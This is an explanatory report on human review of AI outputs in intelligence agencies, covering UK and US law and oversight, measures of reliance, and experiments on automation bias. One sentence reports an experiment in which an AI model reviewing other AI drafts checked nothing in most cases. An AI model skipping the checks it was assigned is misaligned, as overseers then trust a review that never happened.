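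Section 110 of the Act disapplies these rights where safeguarding national security requires it, since an intelligence agency can seldom tell a suspect that its software has made a decision about him. It also disapplies many of the data protection regulator's enforcement powers on the same ground. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed, though a person directly affected can appeal against the certificate to a tribunal.

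Even without the exemption, Part 4 would not apply to much of what the agencies do with AI. A model that mistranslates the shipping agent's message has not made a decision about him, and a model that ranks his message 6,000th has not obviously made one either. If a navy later boards a ship, an officer will have given the order, so the decision is not solely automated, even if no one checked the translation behind it.

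It therefore matters how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. For most organisations and the police, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now treats a decision as solely automated if it had no *meaningful* human involvement, so having an employee click "approve" on everything does not exempt those decisions from the rules. But Parliament did not add that test to Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, so an intelligence agency could argue that section 96 does not apply as long as somebody had the chance to say no.

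Outside the intelligence services, the 2025 Act also allowed organisations to automate many more decisions. While it was still a bill, campaign groups objected in Statewatch's *UK undermining data protection rights and putting EU agreements at risk* that people would lose the existing right to avoid solely automated decisions except where these used the most sensitive kinds of data. The Act therefore gave ordinary organisations a weaker restriction with a better definition of human involvement, while the intelligence services kept the older restriction, which does not require the involvement to be meaningful.

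### Whether British warrants already cover AI

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 contains most of the legal controls on British intelligence work. It governs interception, hacking and the use of bulk data, and it created the "double-lock" on the most intrusive warrants. After GCHQ intercepts messages in bulk, its staff may select content for examination only for approved purposes, and only when necessary and proportionate.

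Privacy International concluded in November 2026 that the Act has not kept pace with AI and that its gaps put people's rights at risk. The group also complained that intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It wants some uses of AI banned, particularly in automated decision-making. In an accompanying article, it described the agencies as using AI "with few guardrails or consequences".

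Section 110 provides an exemption from data protection law, and the Equality Act excuses proportionate acts done to safeguard national security. The Human Rights Act has no such general exemption. Under it, the agencies may interfere with someone's privacy only if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The person can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but people rarely know they have anything to complain about.

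The contrary view is that the existing oversight system can handle AI. According to UKAuthority's *RUSI report highlights problems for AI in national security*, RUSI recommended "an agile approach within the existing oversight regime". A sensible argument for this is that reading someone's messages is an intrusion whether a person or a machine does it, and a commissioner deciding whether a warrant is proportionate can find out what the agency will do with the results. Lawmakers would then not need to rewrite the law each time the software changed.

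*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023), from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, offers a structured set of questions that a commissioner might ask when judging whether automated analysis is proportionate. They cover the datasets, the results, human inspection, the design of the tool, data management, and timelines and resources. The questions are guidance and are not legally binding.

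Proportionality can also count against human review. Many people would find it more intrusive for a person to listen to their private call than for a machine to transcribe it. Having an analyst read a random sample of the messages that a triage model rejected would be a good test of the model. But the analyst would be reading the messages of people in whom the agency had no particular interest, and the agency would have to justify the selection. An oversight body that wants such tests may need to help the agency find a lawful way to run them.

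Privacy International has the better case specifically on human review. A commissioner can ask how carefully people check a model's output, but the existing system does not require the agency to have an answer. Agencies must report certain errors to IPCO, but these are failures to comply with legal requirements, such as intercepting the wrong phone. If GCHQ intercepts the right phone under a valid warrant and a model then changes "should" to "will", GCHQ has not necessarily made a reportable error. RUSI itself found it unclear how ethical principles for AI should work in practice, and thought the agencies might need their own guidance.

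### What American policy required, and what remains

US requirements for human review have come mainly from the executive branch, which can withdraw them as easily as it issues them. In July 2020, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, published an AI ethics framework. It consists largely of questions for staff to consider, including at what points, if any, the process needs a person, who is accountable, and how the agency will ensure human involvement if the output could affect someone's constitutional rights. The framework describes itself as a guide, not a checklist, and no outside body enforces it.

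In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, along with a governance framework that agencies had to follow. The framework set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its risks and test it in realistic conditions. The agency also had to ensure that people gave appropriate consideration to AI-based decisions, that someone was accountable for them, and that operators had enough training to interpret the output and guard against over-reliance.

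The uses that the 2024 framework prohibited included distributing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning that made this clear to readers. This rule was still formally in force in April 2026, when the CIA disclosed that it had used AI to generate a report. If the report was fully autonomous, as some accounts said, its readers should have received a warning, but the rule would not have required anyone to check the report's accuracy.

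The framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum practices and left agencies largely to supervise their own compliance. But an inspector general could at least have asked for the risk assessment, the training records or the written reasons for a waiver, and reported to Congress if they did not exist.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance" (section 3(f)). The 2024 framework is the most obvious piece of associated guidance, so its duties ended too. The rescission does not clearly cover the 2020 ethics framework, which predates the Biden memorandum by four years and did not depend on it. However, agency heads must update all their relevant policies to fit the new memorandum.

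| Duty in the 2024 framework | Position under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Human consideration of high-impact AI decisions | Revoked; any successor depends on a new governance policy |
| Operator training that addresses over-reliance | Replaced by a curriculum on using AI and on its capabilities and limitations |
| Warning on reports based solely on AI output | Revoked; no equivalent in the memorandum |
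| Risk assessment and testing before high-impact use | Replaced by a general testing requirement and new standard methods |
| Accountability for AI-based decisions | Kept in general terms; commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use |

The memorandum does not mention automation bias. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This describes a person on the loop, so a supervisor could meet the requirement by monitoring a dashboard, without opening any translations.

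The memorandum also tells agencies to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It leaves agencies to decide whether a slow human check counts as an unnecessary barrier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

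The governance policy, which was due by 3 September 2026, could restore some of the lost duties. The White House told officials to keep it consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum that sets the rules for the rest of the federal government. Those rules require human oversight and operator training for high-impact uses, but the qualifier gives officials wide discretion to omit these requirements. NSPM-11 does not require officials to publish the policy. They also had to prepare a classified annex by the same September date, and the training curriculum and standard testing methods were due a month later.

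The curriculum could still help reviewers, because it must cover AI's limitations, and a good course on those would include people's tendency to miss them. But an agency could also meet the requirement with just a presentation on how models generate false information. The order gives nobody a right to sue over the training, and enforcement falls to the president and the agency heads, whom the order also directs to move faster.

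### Who could check in Washington

An inspector general can still examine human review inside one agency. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which can examine it across agencies, lost most of its capacity to do so in January 2025. Congress created the board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to examine how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy and civil liberties, and it has access to classified material. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, but President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

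Without a quorum, the board can't open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Even with all its seats filled, it can only advise, and its remit is counterterrorism. With a quorum, it could examine a model that ranks terrorism suspects, but probably not one that translates messages about machine parts.

The Pentagon is also relevant because the NSA and several other intelligence agencies are part of it. Its Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in military AI through testing, assessment and monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found problems with staffing and collaboration in the department's efforts to put its principles into practice. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported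 that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February.

The department had also moved the division's parent office down a level, and since August 2025 the office's head has reported to the under-secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary of defence. A council that was supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Twenty-nine of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026.

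In the summer of 2025, the auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and three did not know. Four said that their office had not identified the system's operational risks. Ten systems are too few to represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI and probably had more. The survey also covered monitoring of the systems, not how well people check their outputs. Still, an office that does not know whether anyone will monitor a system's outputs is unlikely to know how often its reviewers catch errors.

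GAO recommended that the department define the council's role and address the division's staffing. The department agreed, but GAO cannot force it to act. Department officials had told the auditors that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while it was being restructured.

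## Automation bias and how it differs from justified reliance

Under the EU's AI Act, reviewers should remain aware of automation bias, but following a machine is often sensible. An analyst who accepts a good machine translation without replaying the recording may lose nothing. To criticise her, an oversight body needs a way to distinguish reasonable reliance on a good model from a habit of letting the model's output replace the evidence.

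People with automation bias follow automated outputs too readily and discount information that contradicts them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, describes the bias as an attitude of blind trust. An inspector would do better to look at behaviour than to ask people about their trust, because people can follow a machine that they don't especially trust. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka had students monitor a simulated flight with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they obeyed about four of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges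 in front of them were always accurate.

### Commission and omission

A person makes a commission error by following a wrong output without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose the analyst's file on the shipping agent includes a port notice closing the berth until Saturday. The model has translated the agent's message as "will leave on Thursday", and she reports a Thursday departure. She may not have opened the notice, or she may have read it and decided that the translation was better evidence. A reminder to open the file would help only in the first case.

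An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the analyst asks a model to extract every mention of machine parts from forty-one translated messages. One of them also contains an order to the ship's crew to switch off the tracking transponder. The model leaves this out because the analyst asked only about machine parts, and the analyst has all forty-one messages open in another window but doesn't read them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how models given a narrow task omit hazards that they would otherwise report. A person who trusts the model is then unlikely to find the hazard on their own.

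An analyst's failure to catch a message counts as automation bias only if she had a chance to notice it. If the triage system ranks a message 6,000th and she can't open anything ranked below 40th, the fault lies with the system and whoever set the cut-off.

Omission errors are also harder for an outsider to find because they can leave a report in which every sentence is true, as happened when the analyst missed the transponder order. A commission error leaves a wrong sentence that someone can trace to its source.

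### Similar errors with other causes

Complacency is a failure to keep watch over a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Giving the linguist ten recordings instead of two hundred should therefore reduce it. But a lighter workload might not prevent automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that researchers have also observed this bias in people with only one task. A linguist with plenty of time to check a single translation can still hear "should" in the recording and defer to the machine's "will".

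Automation bias overlaps with automation complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a joint explanation based on attention. But general inattention can't fully explain the bias. In Skitka's experiment, students with the computer aid missed, on average, more than two of the six events it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed almost none.

Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure on a later estimate, whatever its source. An analyst who would have counted fifteen crates in a blurred photograph sees a model's estimate of forty and writes thirty. She hasn't adopted the model's answer, but it has raised hers, and a colleague's guess of forty might have had the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened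 the racial disparity in them.

An analyst with confirmation bias favours evidence that fits what she already believes. If she wants to prove that a supplier ships missile parts, she may accept the word "will" in a translation because it suits her theory. She would also accept it from an informant, but she would check a translation that cleared the supplier. An analyst with automation bias would accept both translations.

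Selective adherence is a related habit of following outputs that fit a stereotype and questioning the others. An analyst might approve every alert about men from one country but investigate alerts about anyone else. Her record might look normal because she would reject plenty of outputs, and a course urging her to be more sceptical of AI would not address her bias. Zerilli and colleagues found some evidence of what they call the "just like I thought" phenomenon, in which officials follow algorithms selectively when the result confirms their suspicions.

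Bias in a model's training data makes its output faulty no matter who reads it. If an agency trains a model on old cases that came mostly from one port, the model may flag too many ships from that port. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) warns that a deferential reviewer can perpetuate or even worsen such a bias. An independent reviewer might do the same if she learned the job from those old cases.

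People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from a system that performs better than they do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, puts more emphasis on automation bias because AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods, such as "will leave on Thursday", instead of obvious failures. Still, a measure of reliance has to cover both mistakes, or an agency could score well by teaching its staff to reject all AI advice.

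### Two measures of reliance

To tell whether a model changed an analyst's mind for better or worse, someone must record her answer before she sees the model's. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures based on this procedure, in which the analyst answers, sees the model's answer, and answers again.

Relative AI reliance = CAIR / CA

Relative self-reliance = CSR / IA

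CA is the number of cases where the analyst was wrong at first and the model was right. CAIR, for "correct AI reliance", is the number of those cases where she switched to the right answer. IA is the number of cases where she was right at first and the model was wrong, and CSR, for "correct self-reliance", is the number of those where she kept her answer. Both fractions run from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance.

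Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the analyst and the model agreed from the start. If both predicted that the ship would leave on Thursday, no one can tell from her final answer whether she relied on the model or on her own judgment.

An older approach counts any acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance, whatever the reviewer's first answer was. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found about ten using each approach. The choice matters when a reviewer lacks the skill to do the task. Someone who approves a wrong translation from a language she doesn't speak has over-relied by the older definition, but relative self-reliance excludes her case because she had no right answer to abandon. A team could therefore score a perfect 1 on that measure and still let most errors through, so an oversight body also needs the error-catch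 rate, the share of all wrong outputs that reviewers detect.

### Ninety-five against eighty

Suppose an analyst and a model each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a message confirms a shipment. The model is right on 95 and the analyst, working alone, on 80. If they err independently, the results look like this:

| | Analyst right at first | Analyst wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76 | 19 |
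| Model wrong | 4 | 1 |

If she always follows the model, she gets 95 right but accepts all five of its errors, including the four she would have caught alone. Her relative AI reliance is 19/19 and her relative self-reliance is 0/4. If she always trusts her own answer, she gets 80 right, and the fractions become 0/19 and 4/4. If she could always tell whether she or the model was right, she would get 99, missing only the question that both got wrong.

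It is optimistic to assume that the analyst's errors are independent of the model's. A crackling phone line that causes the model to make errors will probably cause the analyst to make them too, in which case she would catch fewer than four of the model's errors.

### Whether deference is a fault

If the analyst knows only these totals, she should defer to the model, because it is right on 19 of the 23 questions where they disagree.

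Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, defend this kind of deference. They judge reliance by the person's strategy instead of the outcome. Seeing the best doctor in the world is a good decision even if the treatment fails. Likewise, a person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of an answer should follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system turns out to be wrong. By that standard, the analyst who lets all five of the model's errors through has relied on the model appropriately.

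Philosophers call a similar case for deference the track-record argument. As Lange (2025) describes it in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, if a source reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two risks making you less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that where a system performs substantially better than people, organisations should effectively bar people from interfering with its outputs. Some evidence supports this view. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Skitka's students got more events right overall with the computer aid than without it, even though they missed more of the events that it failed to flag.

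Lange nevertheless rejects replacing one's own reasons entirely with an AI system's output. These outputs often come without reasons or any sign of uncertainty, so users who have set aside their own reasons have little to help them notice a failure. Lange thinks people should treat an output as one strong reason among others, and that few current systems warrant even default deference. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) likewise argues that high accuracy does not make a system an authority that people are obliged to follow.

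These arguments concern what someone should believe, but a reviewer is also employed to check the model. An analyst who only wants to know when the ship sails can reasonably accept the model's answer. But if an agency employs her to check that answer and she never disagrees with it, the agency gets 95 right answers with or without her. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

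A formula in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) makes the reviewer's contribution explicit:

Final accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q)

Here p is the probability that the model is wrong, and q is the probability that the reviewer catches and corrects the error. If p is 0.05, accuracy is 95% with a reviewer who catches no errors and 99% with one who corrects four in five, so the reviewer's value depends entirely on q. The formula assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct output, but real reviewers sometimes do. An inspector should count those cases too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score best.

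Judging her by final accuracy alone would reward the wrong behaviour, because she would score 95 for approving everything and 80 for ignoring the model and doing the work herself. The paper proves that if people's pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as the model improves. Intelligence agencies don't usually pay by the translation, but a manager who rates analysts on final accuracy gives them much the same reason to stop checking.

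So the analyst may be rational to defer to the model while the agency is wrong to count her as a check on it. If an agency believes that its reviewers can't improve on a model, it can argue for using the model without review and offer evidence of the model's accuracy, but it can't then reassure the public that people catch the errors.

Skipping a check is a sign of automation bias only if the check was worth making, which depends partly on the effort it takes. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), written for telecoms engineers, recommends verifying an output if the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of verifying. Suppose that 5% of translations are wrong, and that replaying a recording takes five minutes and reveals four out of five errors. The linguist will catch one error in every 25 checks, or roughly one every two hours. That time is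 worth spending if the translation could lead a navy to board a ship, but perhaps not if it will sit in a background file.

But the linguist doesn't set all the costs. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which every minute spent on one draft delays the others, so reviewers with longer queues check fewer drafts. Skipping checks in this way needs no psychological bias. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model that reviewed other AI drafts checked nothing in three out of four cases when its instructions gave an error rate of 2%. (The experiment is no evidence about people, but the arithmetic is the same for them.)

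### What she would need in order to disagree selectively

The analyst can't tell from the totals which four of her 23 disagreements with the model she should win. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following a model too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it on the wrong items. Two analysts who each override the model on four of 100 questions both accept 96 outputs, but their scores can differ. An analyst who overrides it in the four disagreements in which she was right scores 99, while one who picks four of the 23 at random scores about 92 on average, which is worse than never overriding.

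To do better than chance, an analyst needs information about the particular item, and the model's errors must have some pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, she should always follow either her own judgment or the model's, whichever is more accurate overall.

A model's errors may depend on the material. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it is unreliable there. Similarly, a linguist could learn that a model does badly on poor phone lines or in a certain dialect. The errors may also follow a pattern in the output. If the model often turns "should" into "will" but rarely does the reverse, she can accept "should" in its output and spend her time checking "will".

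Suppose that five of the 23 disagreements involve a "will" on a poor line, and she is right about three of them. If she overrides the model on those five and follows it everywhere else, she gains three right answers and loses two, for a total of 96. Final accuracy barely changes, but she catches three of the model's five errors.

A quick way to verify the answer would be even better. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people check the answer. A path drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. For a translation, the equivalent might be a link to the two seconds of audio in which the agent says "should". Highlighting the words that most influenced the model would help less, because those words could look sensible even when the translation is wrong.

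*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes that explanations must allow verification. An explanation can also help if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. For example, an oddly chosen citation in a summary might prompt the analyst to open the source, even though the citation alone can't establish what the source means.

Lange's rule for deference covers evidence from outside the model too. A person should defer by default to a system that has proved its reliability, but withhold or revisit that deference on any of four grounds:

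- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, such as a dialect that the agency never tested.
- The system shows a bias or recurring error, such as turning "should" into "will".
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees, such as a linguist who has translated the same call.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the port notice closing the berth.

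An analyst can apply the last two if she has access to other sources and time to read them. For the first two, she depends on the agency to tell her where it tested the model and how the model failed.

She could also answer all 100 questions before seeing the model's answers, then replay the 23 recordings on which they differed. She would get 99 right if the second hearing settled every disagreement correctly. But the model would save her no time, because she would already have done the whole job herself. An agency that bought the model to clear a backlog would have time to do this only for its most consequential outputs, or for a sample.

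## What experiments show about deference to AI

Psychologists have been planting errors in automated advice since the 1990s to see who accepts them. In some experiments people accept most of the errors, and in others fewer than one in ten. Much of the difference comes from who took part, how easily they could check the advice and what the researchers counted. An oversight body could not simply apply any of these percentages to an intelligence agency.

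### Three older experiments

The classic early study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), used a simulated flight task. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid, which prompted them correctly for 88 of the events, gave no prompt for six and gave wrong instructions for the other six. Only one of the students with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter obeyed every one.

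Aviation Today (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. The study's abstract also says the students without the aid performed better, which was true of the six events that the aid failed to mention. Over all 100 events, though, the aided students averaged 89 correct responses and the others 84, according to Skitka's report to NASA, so a manager who saw only the totals would have chosen the aid. The students were working for course credit and had to do a joystick task at the same time, so a trained employee with less to do might have caught more of the aid's errors.

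In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow a machine more readily than they follow a person. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Both groups followed it about equally often, which the researchers took as evidence against automation bias. In a second experiment, participants followed a low prediction more readily if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, whether they believed it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A third experiment tested Dutch civil servants soon after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor a greater readiness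 to follow low predictions for teachers with Moroccan-sounding names.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 experiments and list this work among the few studies that found no automation bias. They also describe a contrary result from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players of a cooperation game relied more on advice labelled as AI than on advice labelled as human. The comparison with human advice matters less to an agency than to a psychologist. An analyst who accepts a wrong translation from an AI as readily as from a colleague shows no automation bias by this test, but the error still goes into the report.

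In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested deference to AI in a national security setting. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

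People's willingness to change an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

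The rate at which people changed their answers is an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because it counts every change and much of the advice was right. People in the middle of the scale may have accepted more good advice as well as more bad. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about real experts.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

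Medical experiments come closer to a reviewer's job because the participants are professionals doing something like their own work. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

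Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions, rating 46% correctly compared with 82% when the suggestion was right. The study compared mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so these figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

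Romeo and Conti report a similar fall in a 2018 experiment by Bond and colleagues, in which 30 doctors interpreted heart traces. When shown a wrong automated diagnosis, the 15 doctors training in cardiology fell from 85% to 42% accuracy, and the other 15 fell from 86% to 27%. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Right advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than at baseline.

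Medical experts deferred much less in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, so on this measure the advice made them slightly less accurate.

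The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the expert was initially right and the AI wrong in only some of the 560, so the rate must be higher among the AI errors that experts had a chance to resist. The experts had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which the radiologists apparently had not, and this may explain some of the gap between the two studies.

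### Soldiers, police officers and analysts

In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer from the shape of the wings and tail.

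When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had a predicted chance of about 8% of switching to it, compared with about 18% for civilians. (The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong.) Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had "extensive testing and training" as when it was still in training, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

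Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust was a bigger problem than deference, because cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds and civilians in 45%. Those figures are probably inflated. Participants counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had altogether. If that total includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

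Factors other than military training could also explain the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and identified aircraft more accurately in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%). The statistical model does adjust for both practice scores and background in AI. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because every participant who could revise an answer had first received advice.

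Firmer evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare*, a study in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting aid. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike could cause high collateral damage. The researchers had expected automation bias, or at least knew that others feared it. The result is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers told +972 Magazine about Lavender. One possible explanation is that participants in an experiment are not under pressure from commanders to produce more targets.

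*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system on Dutch police officers and found that they selectively followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Such an officer will reject recommendations that look odd but won't catch errors he would have made himself, and the system's agreement may make him surer of those errors.

A 2023 monograph from the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, reports that experienced professionals engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms. It also reports that participants believed they relied more on the AI's advice when it came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no such increase. Interviews with reviewers may therefore give an inaccurate picture of how much they rely on AI.

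Two experiments are closer to analysts' work, but neither measured deference to wrong advice. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people 50 media articles and a series of realistic intelligence tasks. Half had a tool that could search and summarise the articles and pick out names. Under time pressure, the people with the tool produced better assessments than the others, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues recruited working US government intelligence analysts in 2024 and tested whether they could tell AI-generated images from real ones.

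An agency can make its analysts available for a controlled experiment, but none of these studies measured how often a working analyst accepts a wrong translation or summary. That is the figure an oversight body would most want.

Some evidence suggests that analysts would defer to AI less than the general public. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it and earned more by working fast. The three that gave experts their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four that found none had also used experts on familiar tasks. But familiar work seems to reduce the bias without eliminating it, since Dratsch's radiologists were experts reading mammograms and still deferred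 heavily.

### Advice in fluent prose

In most of these experiments the advice was a label, a number or a short instruction, whereas a language model can supply a page of reasoning in confident English. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The warning is not an experimental finding. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the same concern plausible but notes that the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

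An August 2026 experiment, reported in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, offers partial evidence on deference to AI. People answered a question, read a model's analysis and answered again. The analyses led some people to correct wrong answers, but with every model except one, they also led a non-trivial number to abandon right ones. Some participants said they deferred to the analysis because they saw it as a reliable or expert source.

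Others gave reasons that should worry an intelligence agency more. Some had focused on a single detail that the model emphasised. Others changed their minds after the model described a bad outcome vividly, which made overlooking it seem worse. Intelligence analysts already fear missing a threat. If a summary of the shipping agent's messages emphasises what the machine parts could do in a missile, an analyst may report a Thursday departure as a precaution, even though no sentence in the summary is false. A before-and-after comparison like this one can't separate the effect of the polished prose from the effect of its content, so the specific concern in the CIA article remains unresolved.

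Written explanations don't necessarily help people resist bad advice from AI. *From Text to Trust* (Li, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which a language model explained how each feature of a case might have contributed to another AI system's recommendation. The explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions unless a separate algorithm chose which ones to show.

Evidence from ordinary working conditions is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, in which the researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which counts against wholesale copying. The comparison doesn't show whether the doctors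 would have noticed an error. They could also question the patient in the room, whereas an analyst with only an English translation has nobody to ask.

### Whether the reviewer improves the result

A human reviewer may add nothing even without deferring too much to the AI. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better than people working without it, but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate.

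Most of those experiments used systems much weaker than today's language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three later randomised trials that gave some doctors a language model and compared them with doctors who had only conventional resources and with the AI alone.

| Trial | Against doctors without the AI | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | No significant difference | AI alone did strikingly better |
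| Patient care, 2025 | Higher scores, but more time | No automatic advantage |
| Diagnosis, 2026, with the AI's opinion first or second | Better | No automatic advantage |

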